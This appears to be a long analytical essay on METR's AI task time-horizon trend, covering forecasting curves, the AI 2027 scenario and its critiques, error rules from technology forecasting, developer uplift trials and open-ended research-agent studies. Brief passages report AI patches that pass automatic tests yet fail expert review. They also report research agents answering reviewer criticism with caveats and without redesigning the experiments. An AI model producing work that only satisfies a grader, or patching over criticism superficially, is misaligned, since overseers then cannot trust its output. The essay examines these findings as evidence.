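METR's logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain why. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) makes this point while applying METR's method to an online collection of mathematical programming problems. It also tries replacing the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take. The two approaches ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size, so it is hard to tell from this kind of data which is right.

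Exponential decay does at least suggest a mechanism, which *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* proposed for METR's results. Suppose a task consists of *n* steps, and the model has the same small chance *p* of an unrecoverable failure at each one. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-p)^n \qquad\text{and}\qquad n_{50} \approx \frac{0.69}{p}$$

where *n*₅₀ is the number of steps at which success falls to one half. With a 1% chance of failure per step, it is 69 steps. With half a per cent, it is 138. Each doubling of the horizon then requires the failure rate to halve, and a model that goes from 99% to 99.5% reliable on single steps can handle jobs twice as long. This fits the explanation from Kwa and colleagues, who attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to recover from mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. A talk titled *Toy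 Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* also splits long tasks into sequential steps. Its model reproduces how the results of different AI models correlate, but it does not yet explain the pattern across tasks.

None of this explains why the failure rate should halve at regular intervals. The usual explanation is that AI companies have increased their inputs exponentially. *METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate that computing power grew three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as horizons grew on the long-run line. If computing power is the cause, the dates on the horizontal axis are only a proxy for it, and the trend should change when growth in spending changes.

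Since 2024, however, horizons have grown faster than computing power. The post attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by trial and error on tasks that a program can grade. Developers could expand this training very quickly because it began as a small part of their total computing. The post also says most of the gain may have come from letting models use more computation on each answer.

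### Arguments for an upward bend

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) makes the most detailed case for faster-than-exponential growth. It forecasts when an "Automated Coder", an AI system that can replace an AI project's whole coding staff, will arrive. The forecast starts with METR's trend line and a guess at the horizon such a system would need, then adjusts the line for several influences. Two of them push the line upwards. AI systems may speed up the research that produces their successors, and some future system should outperform people at tasks of every length. That system's horizon would be infinite, which a straight line on METR's chart can never reach.

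The simplest version of such a curve makes each doubling a fixed percentage quicker than the one before. If the first takes 6.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, then *n* doublings take 6.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months. That total can never exceed 65 months, however large *n* becomes. Starting from 12 hours, the two kinds of growth compare as follows:

| Horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
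|---|---|---|
| One working month | 25 months | 21 months |
| One working year | 48 months | 35 months |
| 125 working years | 93 months | 51 months |

The shape of the curve hardly affects the projected date for a one-month horizon, and the choice of slope affects it far more. For distant targets, the date depends almost entirely on the shape. Moss's reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found the same with real data. A straight line put a 125-year horizon between June 2031 and October 2033, while a line that bends upwards put it between July 2028 and March 2032, even though both fit the existing results equally well.

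The AI Futures model has a parameter for this bend, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. According to Kwa, changing it can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing its value. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, got a median of late 2030 from the model but moved his own to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes and data shortages that the model leaves out. His range from the 10th to the 90th percentile runs from 2027 to 2085. The new model's median for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the previous version's, and the forecasters say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. A researcher who follows such forecasts should check whether a new date comes from new evidence or from a change to the model.

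*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* looks for the upward bend in the success curves themselves. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so if a model's success rate falls no faster than theirs, a horizon defined by comparison with people becomes infinite. The post uses a trend towards shallower curves to estimate when models will reach that point, though its author calls the trend quite noisy. A stronger reason to doubt the estimate is that METR's March review found its method predicted unseen results better with one steepness for all models than with a separate steepness for each. Nguyen and Fithian reached much the same result. The differences in steepness between models may be mostly noise, in which case a trend in them can't support a date.

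### Arguments for slower growth

*METR Time Horizons* bases its prediction of a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 on computing budgets. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of a company's computing power, the company can no longer scale up that training cheaply, and time horizons should go back to doubling roughly every seven months. The post adds that computing power itself can't grow at the present rate for long after 2030, because the cost would reach trillions of dollars. The AI Futures forecasters also expect limits on chip production, investment, energy and hiring to slow the trend at some point.

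A slowdown of this kind would mainly affect plans that depend on longer horizons. Suppose horizons doubled every 89 days from February 2026 until the end of the year, and every 196 days after that. The best model would already have a horizon of about 157 hours when the pace dropped, so the date for a one-month horizon would barely change. But the date for a horizon of one working year would move from November 2027 to the end of 2028.

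Some readers of that post thought the slowdown had already begun. On a chart of 80% horizons, they saw a burst of progress up to o3 and then a return to the earlier slope, with Opus 4.6 close to the line. One added that METR staff also suspected noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. But the 80% series is no more reliable a guide to the current pace, because METR's March review found that reasonable alternative curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% while lowering their 50% horizons.

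*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that growth could soon stop. It fits an S-shaped curve to 15 leading models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and puts the curve's steepest point at June 6, 2025. An S-curve of this type is halfway to its ceiling at its steepest point. The best models on either side of that date had horizons of about 94 and 138 minutes on the original suite, so the curve's ceiling must be between three and five hours.

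Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They measured the errors in minutes, not doublings, so missing a 150-minute horizon by ten minutes adds 100 to the total before averaging, while overestimating GPT-2's horizon tenfold adds almost nothing. The comparison mostly rewards a good fit to the last few models, and METR had not fitted its line for that purpose. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curves on the same data they had fitted them to. They say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to replace it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) puts the S-curve first in a list of wrong predictions that a trend would flatten, because the next model released was far above the curve.

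Ge and colleagues also have a better argument, which that model's result did not refute. They treat the horizon as the product of a model's base ability and its reasoning ability, each following its own S-curve. They estimate that base ability began to level off in November 2024, just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and that reasoning ability would begin to level off in June 2026. They prove that when several such curves follow one another, their product keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. On this view, the trend line has stayed straight because breakthroughs happened to arrive in time, and it will continue only if another one as large as reasoning does too. Their projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026, so earlier results could not have distinguished between them.

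*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* offers a rule for anyone with no opinion about breakthroughs. If you know only how long a process has lasted, a reasonable guess is that it will last about as long again. The chance that a trend of age *a* survives another *t* years is then *a*/(*a* + *t*). AI has improved steadily for seven years, so the rule gives a 7/9, or 78%, chance of at least two more. Two more years would be long enough for the slowest of the three slopes to reach its one-month date in February 2028.

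The same rule gives the faster trend lower odds of continuing. In February 2026 the 89-day doubling trend was only about two years old. It had about a 70% chance of lasting the 11 more months needed to reach its own one-month date, and a below 30% chance of lasting five more years. These odds assume no other information, and the arguments about computing budgets are a reason to lower the second figure further.

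### Whether other measures agree

The best-known alternative to METR's chart is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines many benchmarks into a single score using a statistical method related to METR's, but it doesn't use the time humans take to complete tasks. Nguyen and Fithian write that the index is broader but harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. METR's chart shows a similar speed-up, with a doubling time since 2024 a little under half its long-run figure. This agreement makes it unlikely that METR's choice of tasks or its human baselines produced the speed-up.

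Kwa and colleagues also checked the trend on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with rough estimates of how long each takes to fix. They again found exponential growth, with an even shorter doubling time. They suspected that the estimates were too low for the easy problems, which would make the trend too steep.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that models' recent progress on its own cybersecurity tasks was faster than the earlier trend implied. The report also gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. This figure is a second calculation from METR's data, so it doesn't independently confirm METR's trend, although it is sometimes quoted as if it did.

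These series are less independent than they look, because they cover many of the same models from the same few companies, and most include a lot of programming. If reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks caused the 2024 speed-up, it would have raised all the scores together, and their growth would slow together once companies could no longer expand this training as quickly. The agreement between the series is good evidence that progress sped up, but it is little help in predicting how long the faster pace will last.

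## How well such projections have held up

People were extending exponential trends long before METR drew one. The best-known example is Moore's law, which predicts that the number of transistors on a chip will double every two years. Farmer and Lafond tested this kind of forecast in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, including hard drives, solar panels, beer and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper.

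For each year in each series, they forecast later costs using only the data available up to that year. They took the average yearly change over the previous five years and extended that trend from the latest cost for up to 20 years. Comparing these forecasts with the actual costs produced 6,391 forecast errors.

### An error rule for trend lines

Farmer and Lafond assume that the logarithm of a cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so an unusually good year leaves the technology cheaper in every later year too. If the average comes from *m* past steps, the expected squared error of a forecast τ steps ahead is

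$$E[\text{error}^2] \approx \sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of one shock. The first term comes from future shocks that nobody can foresee, and the second from misjudging the average speed. With six past steps, the typical error one step ahead is σ√(1 + 1/6), or about 1.1σ. Three steps ahead it is σ√(3 + 9/6), or about 2.1σ.

In practice the errors are larger. A forecaster who estimates σ from the same six steps should multiply the expected squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which raises the two figures to 1.4σ and 2.7σ. Good and bad years also tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond observed squared errors about twice what the rule predicts for independent yearly shocks.

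These errors are more useful for planning when converted into time. Transistor costs fell by about 0.5 a year on the logarithmic scale, with a σ of 0.24. By the basic rule, a three-year forecast from six years of data would typically be wrong by 0.51, or about one year's progress. DNA sequencing improved faster but much less steadily, so the same forecast would be wrong by about two years' progress.

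Technologies that improved faster generally had larger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to this pattern. If METR's time horizons followed the same pattern, the basic rule's typical error under one curve would be six months of progress for a one-year forecast and 12 months for a three-year one. Under the other curve, the errors would be ten and 20 months. These estimates are rough because horizons have grown faster than any of the 53 technologies' costs fell.

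METR's data may break the rule's assumptions in several ways:

- The rule needs equal time steps, but AI companies release models at irregular intervals.
- It treats every deviation from the trend as permanent. A measurement error in one model's horizon disappears when METR measures the next model, so part of METR's noise doesn't accumulate.
- It assumes a constant average speed, and horizons have grown faster since 2024. If AI systems start to speed up AI research, the average will keep changing as horizons grow.
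- It needs a stable unit. Farmer and Lafond call this a problem throughout technology forecasting, and METR changed its task suite in January 2026.

The study's choice of technologies is also a weakness. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that had improved, and they judged improvement over each whole series, including the years they later forecast. This excludes some technologies whose progress stalled, so the forecasting record probably looks a little better than it would have to someone who picked a technology in advance. Even so, long-range progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though the difference was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

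Two of their findings are relevant to extending METR's line. Forecasts that started from the latest value were more accurate on average than those from a line fitted to the whole series, especially over short periods. That favours starting from the newest model, unless its score is mostly measurement error. Errors also shrank as the forecasts used more years of history, up to 16 years, the longest span that could be tested properly. That favours the long-run slope over the recent one, although the recent slope has predicted METR's results better so far.

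### METR's projection from March 2025

Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon in late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. They had some reason to trust the long-run slope. They first measured only models from 2023 onwards, which gave a doubling time of about six months. They then wrote their shortest tasks so that they could test older models, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 lay close to the line implied by the newer ones. This was a fair test of the trend, although it extrapolated backwards in time.

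The projected date is still in the future, but progress so far can be compared with the forecast. In the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the best horizon grew from 59 minutes to 12 hours, which would have taken about 25 months at the long-run pace. The forecast was therefore too slow by 13 months' progress in its first year, somewhat more than the six to ten months that the basic rule suggests. An error of that size isn't extraordinary by the standards of other technologies.

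The paper also contained a faster forecast, based only on models from 2024, with a doubling time of 104 days. At that rate, a 59-minute horizon would grow to ten or eleven hours in a year, very close to the published result. Extending the trend put half the probability of a one-month horizon in 2027 and early 2028. The researchers sensibly gave this forecast much less weight because so few models supported it, but a reader who remembered only the headline dates would have planned for too much time.

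Progress now has to slow down for the headline interval to prove correct. Starting from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, doublings would have to take nearly nine months on average for a one-month horizon to arrive no earlier than late 2028. But if METR's lowest estimate for Opus 4.6, just over five hours, is right, the long-run pace would be slow enough.

The interval was narrower than the researchers' uncertainty. It covered noise in the tasks, runs, human completion times and choice of models, but not future changes in the growth rate or any gap between the tests and real work, which they said made up most of their uncertainty. They also thought training models to act over many steps was more likely to raise the growth rate than lower it, and so far they have been right.

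In his January 2026 post for METR, Kwa wrote that the paper "did well" on the two numbers he considers most important, the long-run slope and the 2030 date. He also wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper's publication. At the long-run slope, they would have grown by a factor of 2.4. His verdict is fair for the slope since 2019, which has changed little, but too favorable for 2025 forecasts based on that slope.

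### Forecasting scores and forecasting effects

A forecaster can be right about the next point on a chart and wrong about what AI systems will do outside the tests, or the reverse. In 2025, forecasters tended to overestimate test scores and underestimate revenue. Respondents to one survey predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, would be 88% at the end of the year, but it was 81%. They also expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn. Planned Obsolescence registered predictions in December 2024 that were also too high on test scores and too low on revenue, with the larger error on revenue.

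The most closely checked AI forecast of this period is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, AI takes over all of a leading company's coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent (far better than people at nearly everything) later that year. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. By publication, none of the authors had a median as early as 2027. If AI progresses more slowly than the scenario describes, that therefore counts against the scenario more than against the authors' own forecasts.

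AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) measured how fast AI had progressed compared with the scenario. A score of 1 means that events kept pace with it, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. The overall score was about 0.65. These are the main results:

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
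| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | behind pace at the end of 2025 |

The overall figure depends on how the graders average the results. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so the group first averaged within categories. A plain average of all 15 gives 0.75, and the median is 0.84. The group also graded its own work, though it published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet for others to check.

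Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's 2025 model that reached full coding automation on the scenario's schedule, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error. The close match to the model is less impressive than it sounds, because the model's curve was still fairly flat in 2025 and the results didn't test the steeper growth it predicts afterward. The curve reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. The best 80% horizons that METR published in late 2025 were about half an hour, so staying on the curve would take nearly eight doublings in little more than a year, or one about every seven weeks.

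The low score for research speed-up came mainly from a mistaken starting point. AI Futures Project explained under the grading that the scenario appeared before METR's trial, in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools. The forecasters then cut their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025, so their new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their old one for its beginning. Coding horizons had kept up with the model, and revenue had beaten the scenario. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said revenue had since moved further ahead. The effect on research lagged, and it is the measure that matters most to a safety researcher who expects AI to speed up its own development.

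Some predictions are even harder to check. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that there is no agreed way to measure the scenario's claims about whether models are truly aligned, meaning that they share their developers' intended goals. Many safety projects are designed for the situations these claims describe, and the accuracy of the claims can't be judged from how well the scenario predicted horizons or revenue.

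People can also agree about scores and still disagree about timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, but it argues that the two beliefs need not go together. Someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still have long timelines because they think the tests are a poor guide to general ability. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. It also sees little reason for forecasters as a group to revise their views much after their predictions for 2025 proved too high.

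### Whether a poor model is better than none

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal examines the code behind the scenario's dates and objects both to the models and to people basing life decisions on them.

The models estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. They gave about 40% probability to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. With their numbers, that curve reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035, but a forecast that is supposed to rest on measured horizons should respond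 far more strongly to a change of that size.

The other ordinary-looking curve in the model also bent upwards, because the simulation assumed that AI would steadily speed up research. Applied to earlier years, that assumption implied that AI progress was about two thirds faster in early 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30% faster. The description of the second, preferred model included a curve fitted to results on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. A widely shared graph of the forecast came from neither model, so horizons later received two scores.

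The critic titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, to show how little the data constrained the forecast. Their predictions for the arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. The critic endorsed none of the curves but agreed with METR's decision to fit nothing more complicated than an exponential to 11 data points.

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that the graph misrepresented the model, and said that the RE-Bench dates combined the fitted curve with their own judgement. They denied that these faults overturned the main conclusion. They also called their forecast the best available and challenged critics to produce a better one. The updated models had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave a 25 to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

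According to *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, much of the dispute is about how closely a model has to match past data. Lifland considers it impossible to test every important influence, and prefers to estimate the untested ones rather than leave them out. That is a reasonable way to form an opinion, but Farmer and Lafond knew the typical error of their forecasts because they had tested thousands of them. Nobody has a comparable record for guesses about how sharply horizons will accelerate, so the spread of dates in such a model mainly shows how unsure its makers feel.

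The critique ends with more controversial advice, which is to avoid "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them" and to make plans that can survive extreme uncertainty about AI. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts most of the technical criticism but rejects this advice. It argues that people who ignore a bad model still act on some other belief about the future, usually the unstated belief that they should stay in the same job, and that this could do more harm if powerful AI arrives early. It found examples of people changing their lives because of *AI 2027*, such as saving less or delaying children, and argues that these seem like reasonable precautions that would do no lasting damage if the forecast proved wrong.

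The post adds that a plan suited to every timeline may not exist. In AI policy, someone with a timeline of a few years might immediately join a state legislature's staff or work with the current administration, while someone with a 30-year timeline might spend a decade gaining expertise. A compromise could serve both cases badly. When it would, even rough evidence about timelines is useful. The post concedes that acting too early might harm policy work more than acting too late, since false alarms damage credibility.

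This is a good argument for planning with a forecast, but not for preferring an elaborate one. A straight line from the latest result, with an error range based on other technologies, is also a quantitative model. It requires guessing fewer numbers, and a reader can see which of them matter. Its error range is too wide to justify choosing a project because of a difference of a few months.

One wrong input made an older forecast, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, far too slow. The model estimated when training an AI as capable as a person would become affordable. A retrospective quoted under the grading post found that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who also worked on forecasts of this kind, had come close on spending and on the price of computing. But they had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was nearer 200%. Over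 five years, a 30% annual gain multiplies efficiency by less than four, while a 200% gain multiplies it by more than 240. The 30% figure came mostly from a study of AlexNet, an early image-recognition system for which the easy gains had already been made. Cotra had said this was the input she was least sure of.

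## What task length says about the abilities your research depends on

Even if the trend holds and the best models reach a 40-hour horizon on schedule, a safety researcher still has to work out what those models could do. Some projects only matter once AI systems can run experiments unaided. Others depend on when AI systems can tell a promising idea from a dead end, or operate ordinary office software through a screen. METR's tasks resemble running experiments much more than they resemble the other two abilities, so the same horizon can be a good guide for one project and nearly useless for another. Researchers call this a problem of external validity, which is how far results on test tasks hold for real work.

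### Why a 12-hour horizon doesn't cover 12-hour jobs

At its horizon a model fails half the time, and some work can't tolerate that. In his January 2026 post for METR, Kwa says that where errors are costly and hard to spot, a job may need a success rate of at least 98% before it is worth automating. METR's logistic curve gives the task length for any success rate *p*:

$$t_p = h \times \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

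With a 12-hour horizon, the 98% horizon is 15 minutes if β is 1 and under six minutes if β is 0.8. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Epoch AI did a similar calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour, and got a 99% horizon of less than a minute.

These figures come from the far end of a fitted curve, not from direct measurement, and a few faulty tasks can change them substantially. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. People aren't reliable on these tasks either. METR's testers succeeded in only about half their attempts at hour-long tasks, though they often failed because they lacked the right expertise or got bored and gave up.

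Missing context further shortens the list of suitable jobs. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin highlights a small test from the appendix of METR's original paper, in which METR's engineers fixed problems in their own code 5 to 18 times faster than outside testers did. At those ratios, a 12-hour horizon covers between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by someone who knows the code.

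Models often lack context that skill can't replace. Epoch AI's example is email, which people still mostly write themselves even though it takes only minutes. Answering a message about a possible job requires knowing whether the user wants the job and when they are free, and following up on a meeting requires knowing what people said there.

Real goals also tend to be vaguer than the ones in METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the surroundings change while the model works and whether a program can fully judge the result. On the messier half, no model they tested succeeded more than 30% of the time. Even those tasks are self-contained, while most jobs that take months involve other people. Kwa says that METR has no tasks with repeated human feedback, so nobody can say whether a model with a three-year horizon could work alone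 for that long or only with a manager's usual guidance.

Then someone has to check the result. Suppose a job would take a researcher *t* hours, and she needs *c* hours to write the instructions and check the model's work. If the model succeeds with probability *p* and she redoes every failure herself, she spends on average

$$c + (1-p)\,t$$

hours, so delegating saves time only if *c* is less than *pt*. For a 12-hour job at the model's horizon, three hours of instructing and checking bring the average down to nine. For a four-hour job, the same model succeeds 75% of the time (if β is 1), and one hour of checking halves the time she spends. The best jobs to delegate are therefore well below the horizon and quick to check. This assumes that she catches every failure, which is harder with an argument about why an AI system is safe than with a program that should run faster.

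There is some evidence that checking is taking more effort. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. Individual developers were still producing more in May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. Faros AI sells this kind of monitoring, and its data can't show how much of the change AI caused.

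### Code that passes its tests

A program that grades a model's work may accept what an expert would reject. To measure how often this happens, METR (2026) hired four people who maintain three of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68%. METR divided the models' approval rates by 68% to adjust for the reviewers' inconsistency.

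Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the automatic grader. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when the maintainers judged their patches than when the automatic grader did. Some of the rejected patches were only untidy, while others broke code elsewhere in the program or did not fix the original problem.

The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after criticism. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, so the result doesn't establish a limit on what the models can do. However, the maintainers overlooked the absence of new tests, which favored the models. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

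For planning, it matters whether the gap between the automatic score and the maintainers' approval rate is growing. The approval rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. METR's comparison is good evidence that test scores overstate usefulness, but weak evidence that they overstate the rate of improvement.

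Automatic grading can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI warns that tests taken from real projects are sometimes too strict because they were written to check one particular fix. METR's maintainers looked at patches that automatic grading had rejected for 27 problems and found a valid one for only one problem, so this error was probably much smaller than the other.

### Whether the tools save time

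Uplift, meaning how much faster people work with AI than without it, is closer to what most planners want to know than a benchmark score is. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR that measured it. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or disallow AI. When AI was allowed, developers usually used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

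The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and machine learning experts predicted a 38% cut. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. This result is a reason for caution when estimating uplift from what users report.

The slowdown can be consistent with the chart, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour and these tasks took only about two. The developers knew their code extremely well. If outsiders need 5 to 18 times as long, the average task would have taken a newcomer between 10 and 36 hours, far beyond the model's horizon, though the ratio is rough.

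METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 5 to 25%, depending on the task and developer, and by about 20% overall under assumptions that deliberately favoured AI.

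By then, many developers refused to do half their work without AI, a problem the first trial had largely avoided. Between 30 and 50% of participants said they were holding back tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR believes the true time saving was probably larger, but calls the data only very weak evidence of its size.

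### Engineering without judgement

Neither trial tested whether AI could do a whole research project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public, and gave the central question of each to an AI agent. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble what a model learned from. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and separate funds for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper on their question as if reviewing it for the conference.

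The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one agent repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the human researchers.

But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. Each agent gave up its most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after experiments too small to show whether those ideas worked. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its method after five. The other agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their papers weren't good enough, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both finished with more than half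 of their model credit unspent.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further runs with newer models.

The rejections alone don't count against METR's chart, because the original projects took months and a model with a horizon of a day or so should usually fail at them. The way the agents failed is more revealing, and it shows that task length doesn't distinguish engineering from research judgment. They got through days of engineering but went wrong on decisions that a good researcher might make in an afternoon, such as whether an experiment was large enough to justify dropping an idea.

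How much this matters for AI progress depends on how companies make their models better. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of that work is open-ended research and how much is improving numbers that a program can measure. The 2025 LessWrong post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* centers on this question. It argues that people who expect AI coders to bring about human-level AI quickly are assuming, rather than showing, that fast trial-and-error engineering is enough. A commenter answered that about five years of such engineering had taken AI from systems that couldn't hold a conversation to ones that could write programs.

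The post also argued that the chart did not support human-level AI before 2030. Important new ideas take between a month and the length of a PhD, so a one-month horizon around 2030 would suggest human-level AI between 2030 and 2040. If AI was already speeding up research, the chart's slope should already reflect that. One of the people behind *AI 2027* replied that the chart had moved his forecast slightly later.

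In 2026 the author added a note to the post saying "It looks like I was wrong!" but didn't specify which claim was wrong. The faster doubling since 2024 undermines the post's dates and its claim that progress was slowing. It doesn't settle whether engineering alone is enough, and the two rejected papers give some reason to think that question is still open.

### The people behind the hours

Witkin mainly criticizes the human times on the vertical axis. METR recruited its testers mostly through its employees' professional contacts. By his count, each task had only about three successful attempts, often by the same few people. METR paid the testers $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task earned the bonus for speed. Witkin argues that most testers could therefore earn more by working slowly, which would make both the tasks and the models' time horizons look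 longer.

The effect of the pay is less obvious than he suggests. According to Epoch AI's essay, the same scheme encouraged testers to guess quickly or give up early and move on to better-paid tasks. His point about expertise is stronger. METR's own comparison supports it, and METR agrees that its times are probably too long for experts in their normal jobs.

Witkin answers the usual defence of the slope by arguing that experts would save much more time on long tasks than on three-second ones, so correcting the times would compress the scale and make growth look slower. He is right in principle, but the effect on the long-run trend is limited. If the times for the longest tasks should be 18 times shorter and those for the shortest need no correction, 10.2 of the 14.4 doublings between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6 remain, and the average doubling time rises from 5.8 months to 8.2. With a fivefold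 correction, it rises to seven months. A project planned over ten years can tolerate that error, but the same error could seriously distort a slope fitted to only one or two years.

Witkin also estimates that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks may have been public in some form, and that about half of those had solutions that models could have memorised. METR later found that removing the public tasks changed most models' time horizons only slightly, which makes this less worrying. Opus 4.6 was the main exception.

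So his essay gives good reasons not to treat the hours as the time "humans" need, but it goes too far in claiming that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the chart. A reader replied that the graph clearly contains some information, and that critics should predict how far its results will generalise and then test those predictions.

### Whether difficulty is a matter of time

*The "Length" of "Horizons"*, another LessWrong post, objects to measuring difficulty in hours at all. Claude Shannon needed about five years to develop information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. The post questions whether Amundsen's achievement was three fifths as hard in any useful sense. Tasks can be difficult because they need new ideas or require persuading someone, and hours don't measure either kind of difficulty well.

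METR can reply that it found the link between task length and difficulty in its data rather than assuming it. Task length accounted for 83% of the variation in the models' average success across the original suite, according to figures in the comments on *How to game the METR plot*. This fell to 51% when a commenter removed the one-step tasks that take seconds. Some drop is expected, because length explains less of the variation when the tasks are closer in length. Still, length leaves about half of the variation unexplained among the remaining tasks, which are the ones that matter now.

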